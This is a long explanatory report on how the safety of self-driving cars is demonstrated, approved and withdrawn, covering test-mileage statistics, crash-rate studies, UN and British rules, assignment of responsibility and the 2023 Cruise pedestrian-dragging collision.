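After 25,000 miles without a crash, the upper limit on the car's crash rate is one every 8,300 miles, more than 60 times the human rate. The car may crash far less often than that, but this test can't show it.

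The 95% means that any car worse than the limit had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this car is better than the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what engineers had reason to believe beforehand.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To establish with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

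n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. More frequent events need less driving.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The result assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independent of other miles, and that neither the car nor the mix of conditions changes during the test. A company that retrains its software every few months is, strictly speaking, testing a different car after each update. Crash risks can also be correlated across miles, since one error in a shared map might cause several crashes in a night. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies how much confidence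 a failure-free record justifies when the tests may not be independent.

The calculation also assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

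*Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, because a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that its fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'. Waymo has since covered almost that distance in service, with about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026 according to its figures for each city. But it drove those miles over several years, in five metropolitan areas and with changing software, so they are not a single test of one car.

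### Why old miles don't simply carry over

When California regulators approved Waymo's larger service area, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times. Suppose 2% of those miles were on freeways. (The share is an assumption.) That is 4.4 million miles, and if nobody died on them, the upper limit on the freeway death rate is

3 / 4.4 million ≈ 68 per 100 million miles

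This is about 62 times the average human rate. The other 215.6 million miles were on city streets and do not lower this limit.

An average also depends on how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true figure there is 90.7%. Both testers missed it despite careful work because their samples were not representative.

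An ordinary ODD lists only which conditions may occur, and Wiesbrock adds how often they occur. Engineers specify how common each condition is by itself and how conditions depend on one another, such as temperature on season. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination. Engineers can use this model to draw representative test cases, calculate how many they need for a given quality target, and reweight old results for a new place.

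Suppose a driverless shuttle brakes harshly twice per 1,000 km on dry roads and ten times in rain. In a city where it does 10% of its driving in rain, the average is 2.8. In a city where it does 40% of its driving in rain, the average is 5.2, although the shuttle is the same. Engineers can predict this before the move by reweighting the dry and rainy results. If the second city also has snow, however, reweighting can't account for it, because the shuttle has no results for snow.

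Wiesbrock shows how to build such a model for automatic trains that must detect obstacles on the track. The frequencies are estimates, and those of rare, dangerous combinations are the most important and the hardest to get right. A representative sample contains very few of these cases, so engineers should test them more often than they occur and then reduce their weight in the average.

### What robotaxi crash rates show

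Crash rates from actual service are the best evidence about the old domain. Waymo's peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares its crash rates with human rates for the same vehicle types, road types and locations. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal. They read the federal crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

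| | Company study | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes, matched by vehicle, road and place | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways |
| Main results, with intervals | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections 96% lower (87–99%) | All crashes 68% lower (60–75%), injury crashes 81% lower (68–89%) |

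The two studies use overlapping data but different methods, and both find a large reduction. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so a stricter benchmark is also useful. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

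Part of the injury reduction comes from empty cars. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes across all the companies that report to the federal database. It found injuries in 28% of the driverless cars' more serious crashes, against 66% for human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the software drives better.

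A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that its cars have 94% fewer crashes that cause serious injuries. Waymo has since raised its figure to 95%, or 55 fewer such crashes, which implies about three crashes compared with the 58 expected from its human benchmark. Waymo describes its human benchmarks as being for surface streets, so the figure doesn't show how the cars perform on freeways.

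An overall average is a poor guide to performance in a new domain, such as a new city. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had just started, the rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles and is compatible with anything from an 87% lower rate to one nearly four times as high. Waymo later reported no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where it would have expected 1.2 from human drivers. Human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result. Less serious crashes there provide much stronger evidence. The rate of crashes with injuries was 86% lower, a difference Waymo calls statistically significant.

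### Smaller crashes, simulation and scenarios

In a new domain, minor crashes accumulate long before there are enough deaths to measure a death rate. At 2013 rates, human drivers would have about eight reported crashes and 0.05 deaths in 4.4 million miles. If the freeway fleet had 20 crashes in that distance, its developer would have good reason to stop, even if nobody had been hurt.

It is harder to conclude from few minor crashes that deaths will be rare, because the ratio of minor crashes to deaths may differ for driverless cars. Jang used a language model to sort crash reports by type and found that the share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Human drivers' ratio of minor crashes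 to deaths would therefore be unreliable for driverless cars, even before accounting for the change to freeway speeds.

A tow doesn't necessarily mean a crash was severe when the car is driverless, because operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after light damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Near misses and takeovers by safety drivers are more frequent than crashes, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that it is still uncertain how these events relate to accidents.

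Simulation can supply rare events in large numbers, but simulated miles can't count as real ones because a simulator contains only the hazards that its developers put in. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. If those counted as real miles and included no deaths, they would put an upper bound of 0.03 per 100 million miles on the death rate, which would have settled the question years ago. Engineers must also check a simulator's predictions against real drives in the new conditions, just as they check predictions of wet braking on a test track.

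Scenario coverage means listing the kinds of situation in a domain and testing each, so the results apply only to the situations listed. The zero-event bound applies here too, so showing that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 lane closures takes 3,000 runs without a failure. A car that meets that standard and encounters a closure every 500 miles could still fail as often as once every 500,000 miles. The runs must also vary as real closures do, since repeating the same cone layout 3,000 times adds almost no evidence.

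### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods combine test results with what engineers believed beforehand. They normally require a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs that engineers can defend, and it uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

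Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with a probability θ that a car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, the car either only just meets that goal, with death rate ε, or is very slightly worse than human drivers, whose rate is p. After n miles without a death, the probability that it is at least as safe as human drivers is

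θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

With θ = 0.9, this reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ = 0.1, it takes 476 million. In the first case, 69 million miles are enough because confidence starts at 90% and only has to rise to 95%. The lower figure is justified only if engineers can support that initial belief, for example with simulations, the record of similar systems and the verification of a simple backup that stops the car.

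### From one domain to another

Suppose the car completes those 69 million miles in city A and then moves to city B. Engineers believe with probability φ that its death rate will be no higher there. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles it must drive in B without a death to reach 95% confidence again.

| Confidence that B is no worse (φ) | Further miles in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
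| 80% | About 170 million |

A car with a long clean record needs 170 million miles in B, though it needed only 69 million in A, because the engineers start with weaker assumptions about B. In A, they were 90% sure of meeting a very ambitious goal. For B, they assume only an 80% chance that the car is no worse than in A. The other 20% includes the possibility that the car is almost perfect in A but slightly worse than human drivers in B, which no amount of driving in A can rule out.

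Engineers with direct evidence about B should therefore include it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, do this for a car that stays in one city as winter turns to summer. They treat each season as a probability distribution over scenarios, as Wiesbrock does for an ODD. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which motivates their 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They find that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter can replace about 120 in summer.

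Their numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, they report a worst-case confidence of about 90% that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. A less favourable prior also meets their stated conditions. It gives an 80% chance that the car fails about once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons, a 10% chance that it fails just over once in 1,000 in both, and a 10% chance that it never fails in winter but fails just over once in 1,000 in summer. Under this prior, the confidence is only 86%, so 90% can't be the worst case. The paper omits the proof that might explain the difference.

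The direction of the change matters more, because widening an ODD usually adds harder conditions, whereas moving from winter to summer makes conditions easier. Nobody could claim 90% confidence that a motorway car is as safe in rain as on a dry road. Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, if θ is 90%, the worst-case confidence is zero when φ is 10% or less. These methods can justify reusing evidence in a similar city, but they are little help in adding rain, snow or freeways.

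### Confidence for a limited time

A developer can put the first few cars on the road without first proving a lifetime death rate. Aviation has a similar problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more but only about 1,000 before certification. Those test flights might support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet, and experience from those months can then support confidence in the next six.

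Bishop and colleagues work out how far each step can go. They begin with a probability P that the self-driving software has no dangerous fault. If it has one, let x be the chance that the fault would have stayed hidden so far. The chance of no mishap over a future period k times as long as the past one is then

(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The method uses the least favourable value of x. A fault with x near 0 would almost certainly have appeared already, and one with x near 1 will probably stay hidden for a long time. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the least favourable value is about 0.7, which gives a 95% chance of no mishap.

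The next table shows how long the same 95% confidence lasts after one year without a mishap. A growing fleet uses up the permitted driving sooner because it keeps adding cars.

| Initial confidence that there is no fault | Constant fleet | Fleet growing at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 82% | 1 year | 0.4 years |
| 90% | 3 years | 1 year |
| 92% | 5 years | 1.45 years |

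This lets a developer choose a safe rate of growth. In one example, a pilot fleet of five vehicles runs for two years with P = 0.92. If ten vehicles then join every month, the period of 95% confidence drops to 10 months. If only three join each month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

The calculation suits a lorry in a mine better than a car on public roads, because nobody can expect the car to be faultless. For cars, Bishop and colleagues use it only as an approximation during early tests, such as the first 100 vehicle-months. The calculation also assumes that the fleet keeps operating in the same way, so adding rain to the ODD means starting again with a new P and no past operation in rain. If P is too optimistic, other road users bear the risk until the developer discovers the error.

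### Joining the evidence in a safety case

None of these kinds of evidence can support a wider ODD on its own. A safety case combines them by dividing the main claim into smaller ones and giving evidence for each. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera can't see lane markings covered by water. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios.

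UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses the safety argument as a whole. Bishop and colleagues explain that, under the standard, developers keep updating the safety case with results from operation. An ODD change calls for a more thorough revision, because each piece of evidence may depend on a condition that no longer holds. For the motorway car, adding rain of up to 2.5 millimetres an hour would affect each claim differently.

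| Claim | Evidence from dry roads | After adding rain |
|---|---|---|
| The driver can resume control | Takeover tests | Reusable in part, but she now takes over in heavier rain |
| The car can stop in time | Braking tests and simulation | Repeat on wet surfaces |
| The car recognises its limits | Tests that it detects a wet road | Replace with tests that it measures rainfall |
| Engineers have found the main hazards | Analysis of dry scenarios | Extend to spray, reflections and standing water |
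| Serious crashes are rare | Crash record in service | Begin a separate record with a small fleet |

If the developer copied the old crash record into the last row, the case would look much stronger without adding any evidence about rain. Writing out each claim makes this easier for a reviewer to notice. The reviewer should also check whether the rows share a weakness. If the simulator and the monitor that triggers the brakes use the same wrong figure for tyre grip, their agreement provides very little evidence.

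A safety case is most useful when it also states which results would disprove it. Suppose the developer predicts one harsh braking event per 10,000 km in light rain, and the first cars record 30 in 100,000 km instead of the expected ten. Chance alone would almost never produce that many. The developer should then suspend driving in rain and find out why the prediction was wrong, even if no one has crashed.

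## Who may grant authority, and who answers for the result?

Whoever reviews a safety case needs the power to reject it. For a self-driving car, the reviewer is often a national vehicle authority, whose approval lets the manufacturer sell the car. The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 cover approval but leave the question of who is to blame if the car hits somebody to national law. Britain has legislated on that question in unusual detail.

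### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN rules come in two versions, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, with the same requirements but different legal effects. They rely more on a manufacturer's processes, arguments and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the drafting group's Japanese co-chair, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For example, the January draft said the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but set no numerical performance limits. Manufacturers have four main duties.

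| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | Example for the motorway car |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited safety procedures from development to the end of the system's life | A named team acts when garages report fogged cameras |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | The evidence includes braking tests in slow queues |
| Monitoring in service | Track performance, report safety problems and update the hazard analysis | Late takeover requests at dusk lead to a report and a stricter light limit |
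| Data storage | Record safety-relevant data and protect it from tampering | The record indicates whether the car or the driver was steering |

Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. An authority that isn't satisfied may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) is stricter about crashes during testing. The manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show how it has dealt with the problem before approval.

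Monitoring can use warning signs that appear before a crash, such as a short distance to the vehicle ahead. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on these signs, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The data came from an American study of human drivers, so an automated car that reacts faster might need a different threshold.

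### Duties towards the fallback user

The UN rules use the term "fallback user" for the person who must be ready to resume driving. Before handing over control, the system must establish that this person is "suitably engaged", which includes touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. Under the draft guidance, that area includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments, and looking at one of them may be enough, depending on the situation. Manufacturers should also test handovers on a realistic range of users, not just on their own engineers, according to the guidance.

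The rules don't clearly define when a handover requested by the system begins, as Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, pointed out in September 2026. Suppose the motorway car announces "prepare to drive in one kilometre", later sounds the full alarm, and then crashes. Without knowing which message started the handover, nobody can say how much time the driver had left.

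These governments and the safety council want the rules to state that an advance notice doesn't start the handover. Under their proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the car would reduce its steering gradually as the driver took over, and could increase it again if she was losing control. If the time ran out before she was ready, the car would bring itself to safety. The text adopted in June included none of these proposals.

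### The two agreements and the date of entry into force

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. If Germany approves a car, the other countries that apply the regulation must generally accept it without repeating the assessment. This saves work, but it also lets a manufacturer apply to whichever authority it expects to be easiest to persuade. According to AFP, more than half of the agreement's 62 parties took part in the vote, which was unanimous.

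Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that doesn't provide for mutual recognition. Its parties include the US, Canada and China, none of which belongs to the older agreement. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation into national law, and to explain in writing if it decides it can't. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China told the drafting group its national standard would follow the draft but add more detail. China published that standard on 30 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

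Reports conflict on when the UN rules take effect. UN News expected this about a month after the vote, a UN official told AFP it would be in January 2027, and All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* said it would be immediate. The last two can both be right because they fit different versions of the rules. The forum's vote immediately established one version, the technical regulation, but that version doesn't bind manufacturers until a country puts it into law.

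The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) settles the timetable for Regulation No. 185. Dated 30 July 2026, it gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object, which would take 13 of the 62. The one-month estimate fits neither version, though it is close to the five weeks between the vote and the notice.

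### Changing the approved conditions

The manufacturer has to describe the system's ODD in its application. To add light rain to the motorway car's ODD, it would have to revise that description and update the safety case. Under the usual procedure for UN approvals, it would then notify the authority that approved the car, which would decide whether to extend the approval and what further evidence it needs.

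According to the draft guidance, the authority can also run its own tests inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. If the new limit is 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, the authority could test the car at 2 millimetres to see how it drives and at 4 to see whether it hands over control.

It is less clear how large a change must be to require a full reassessment, and the drafting group listed updates and their thresholds as topics for later work. In October the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's own management processes, which GlobalAutoRegs says would avoid re-approval of model updates. Approving those processes in general would give manufacturers much more freedom than the FDA does when it approves specified changes to medical devices in advance.

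### The British user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle that can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. The safety principles used in this test must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances each feature may drive, so these limits have legal force.

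Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself. The regulator can fine it or order it to put matters right. Withholding safety information from the regulator or providing false safety information can be a crime, and both the company and individuals in it can be liable.

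A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so. While the self-driving feature is driving, she has immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She still has to be fit to drive, and she has to make sure the car is insured and any children are wearing seat belts. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing it.

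The Act calls a takeover request a transition demand. The demand must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until that time runs out. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The user's immunity ends when she takes control or when the time runs out, whichever comes first. Nobody can rely on these rules in an ordinary private car yet, because the government planned to have the full scheme in place only in the second half of 2027.

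### A crash 5 seconds and 15 seconds after the request

Suppose Britain has authorised the motorway car with a transition period of ten seconds. The car is travelling at 50 km/h when rain makes it issue a request.

| | Crash after 5 seconds | Crash after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| She hasn't taken over | She has immunity | Her immunity ended five seconds earlier |
| She has taken over | She took over at 3 seconds and is the driver | She took over at 8 seconds and is the driver |

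If she is still reading when the car hits a van after five seconds, the company has to explain the crash to the regulator. If she takes the wheel at three seconds and the car still hits the van, a court would judge her against what a careful and competent driver could have done in the remaining two. She may well be cleared, but she would have to rely on that argument, which she wouldn't need if she had kept reading. The rule therefore gives a cautious user a reason to leave the car in control during the transition period, even when she can see it making a mistake.

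The crash after 15 seconds is different because the car has probably stopped. If it starts braking at ten seconds and slows at 4 metres per second squared, it stops at 13.5 seconds. Another vehicle has then probably run into it, and that vehicle's driver may carry most of the blame. Although the user has lost immunity, prosecutors still have to prove an offence, which would be hard if she had suffered a stroke.

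If she took over at eight seconds, she has been driving for seven when the crash happens. The law treats her as fully in control from the moment she took over, but the driver in the invented takeover described earlier needed about ten seconds after taking the wheel to drive steadily. A court can allow for this gradual recovery when it judges her driving, but the allowance depends on evidence.

That evidence may be incomplete. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late change to the technical regulation requires visual images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after, presumably counted from the recorded event. If the crash came more than seven seconds after the request, the images would miss the request and investigators would need the car's log. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the log's timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, so it could be unclear whether a crash about ten seconds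 after the request fell inside the transition period.

An injured pedestrian shouldn't have to wait for compensation while others work out who was responsible. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. If the user was driving, her motor insurance covers her liability to the victim.

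### Tracing responsibility to a person

Gillespie starts from legal authorities' presumption that humans are ultimately responsible for whatever an automated system does. Harm may come from misuse or bad design, so the responsible person may be a user or a designer, but there must be one. He designed the hierarchy of authorised power described earlier, with a human leader at the top, to make that person identifiable.

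There is a strong practical case for naming a responsible person or company in advance. A machine can't compensate a victim or be deterred by prison, and if every participant can blame the software, nobody has much reason to make it safer. The named party also has a reason to demand evidence before accepting the job. The British Act mostly names a company, which can pay and can change the software, but each of its employees may have contributed only a little to the fault.

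Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for human control that don't require a person to operate the system directly. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts in its environment. A car that keeps to its speed limit but ignores a child beside the road would fail this condition. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

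*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) turns this into four properties that engineers can design for. People should specify the morally sensitive situations in which the system may act. The people and the system should have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. The system's actions should be explicitly linked to people who are aware of their responsibility. For the motorway car, the second property rules out a display that leaves the driver unsure whether she or the car is steering.

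Responsibility for a crash is harder to trace when one AI model performs the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing an action. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has asked a UN group to consider such systems because their decisions are hard to reproduce and the causes of accidents are hard to find. Investigators could still identify the company that released the model, but they might not find any engineer's decision that caused the crash.

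Responsibility can also be unclear when different companies make the car and its driving system. Some manufacturers might buy a complete driving system from a supplier, and Britain has given the UN group a paper on the benefits and problems of approving such systems separately from the car. Separate approval would avoid repeated assessments, but the paper lists unclear legal responsibility among the problems. If the car's brakes respond later than the supplier's software is designed for, each company could blame the other.

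### Blame for what a person couldn't prevent

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people near an automated system can absorb the blame for failures over which they had little control. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology and its maker rather than the passengers. A requirement to find a responsible person could make this worse, because the operator is usually the easiest to find.

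A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports the objection only in part. A test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for periods when Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. Investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

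Someone in her seat could therefore have prevented what she was blamed for. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened, and it had earlier removed the second employee from its test cars. Gillespie's requirement identifies a person in this case but doesn't determine how much of the blame is hers. Matching responsibility to ability and authority works better because it also points to the managers who could have changed the job.

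The same distinction applies to the driver on the motorway. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for being sober and staying in her seat, since she can do both throughout the journey, but not to punish her for failing to control the car on a wet road within two seconds. It is fair to make a company pay even when nobody there was careless, because it profits from the cars and can spread the cost across all of them. Criminal punishment of an individual needs stronger grounds, such as a manager hiding a known fault. Under these principles, somebody may have to pay for a crash even though nobody deserves punishment, which is better than punishing whoever was nearest.

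### Human judgment over weapons

The US Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each use of force. The design requirement is in the version of Directive 3000.09 issued on 25 January 2023, which replaced the one first issued in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

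The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a paper for UN talks in 2018, the US government explained that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that judgment differs from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a machine recommends has control but exercises almost no judgment. A commander might exercise more judgment by studying an area, confirming that no civilians are there, and launching a weapon that spends the next 20 minutes searching it for tanks.

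Like the engineers who set an ODD, that commander makes her main decision before the machine acts. The weapon must complete its attack within the period and area she intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. The people who authorise, direct or operate it must comply with the law of war and the applicable safety rules.

A weapon covered by the review process needs approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first, and the head of acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that there are plans for realistic tests and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Some systems are exempt, including supervised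 defences that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles, where waiting for approval of each shot could be fatal. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

An approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. For example, if engineers adapt a weapon approved for attacking ships at sea so that it can attack vehicles near a town, the new targets and surroundings should trigger a review even if the software stays the same. This list gives developers a clearer starting point than the UN car rules do, although officials still have to decide which changes are substantial. Smaller changes still require testing, including those the system makes to itself through machine learning.

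The objection about unfair blame is harder to answer here. The commander has no equivalent of the user-in-charge's immunity, and she may be unable to recall the weapon if a school bus enters the area ten minutes after launch and the weapon mistakes it for a tank. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have known at launch, such as whether the road was in use and how the weapon had performed in tests with buses. If the testers had left buses out and told her the weapon was reliable, they would bear more of the responsibility.

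## How is authority withdrawn once it has been given?

A commander who can't recall a weapon after launch can't take back the authority she gave it. Authority given to road vehicles is easier to withdraw, though how long this takes depends on who withdraws it. A driver can take the wheel in a second, a developer can bar its whole fleet from a type of road within hours, and a regulator may need weeks to suspend a permit.

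| | Operator | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Seconds | Minutes or hours | Days to months |
| Who can act | A driver or remote worker | The company that controls the software | A vehicle authority |
| Usual evidence | What she can see | Fleet data and incident reports | Company filings, police reports, investigations |
| What it affects | One vehicle | Every vehicle that receives the change | Every vehicle covered by the order |
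| What the machine does next | Gives up control or stops | Avoids or leaves the excluded conditions | Nothing, until the company acts |

A regulator's order to take self-driving cars off the road goes to the company that operates them, so the cars keep driving until the company parks them or changes their software. A US safety recall is weaker, because it requires the maker to repair a defect but doesn't usually ban the cars from the road in the meantime.

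### Overriding one vehicle

An override is fast because the person doesn't have to convince anyone else. The driver of the motorway car can take over on a hunch, and if she is wrong, she has only interrupted her reading.

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take back control, and overriding it from outside can be dangerous. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that when a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on 6 November 2026, footage showed an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

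California gives emergency workers a safer way to override a car that has already stopped. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires that they be able to reach the company's remote staff through the car's voice link within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the emergency worker move it, or move it as the worker directs. The voice link is of little use for stopping a moving car, because a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds.

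### Why revocation is more than switching off

A moving car that loses its authority still has to get somewhere safe. If a company bans its fleet from freeways at noon, cars on city streets can take another route, but those already on a freeway have to keep driving to the next exit. The ban must therefore let them keep enough authority to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre or leave the freeway.

Under California's emergency geofencing rules, a local emergency official can send a company an electronic message that closes an area, for example around a fire. The company's cars must then leave the area or stay out of it. The company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but the area may not be clear by then, since a robotaxi stuck behind a fire engine can't leave.

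A lost connection can block a command to withdraw authority. One solution is to make permission expire unless the company renews it, as some software credentials do. Suppose a car's permission to use freeways lasts ten minutes and the company normally renews it every minute. If the company withdraws it, a car without a signal continues for at most ten minutes, or about 11 miles at 65 mph, before it starts to leave the freeway. A one-minute permission would cut that to just over a mile, but a short network failure could then send every car in the area towards the exits at once.

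People also need to know who has control after the change. If the manufacturer of the motorway car withdraws its feature overnight, the driver finds out when she presses the button and nothing happens. If the manufacturer withdraws it while she is reading at 50 km/h, the car has to ask her to take over and keep driving until she responds or it can stop. A firefighter reaching under a robotaxi needs confirmation that neither the software nor a remote worker will move it. A spoken exchange like the one pilots use could provide that confirmation.

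### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. She landed in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped.

The car then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph before stopping again, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023). She suffered severe injuries. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had detected a person but misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision.

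After a minor side impact, pulling over may be sensible because it clears the lane. Here the car had already stopped, and the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk created the danger. Requiring the car to stay still after possible contact with a person until a human has checked would have prevented the dragging. It would also leave more lanes blocked after harmless bumps.

### What Cruise told the regulators

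Cruise sent a safety team and contractors to the scene that night, and they took over 100 photos and videos. One person photographed a trail of blood on the street, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

Cruise representatives met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not disclose that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked for the full video, which it received on 13 October.

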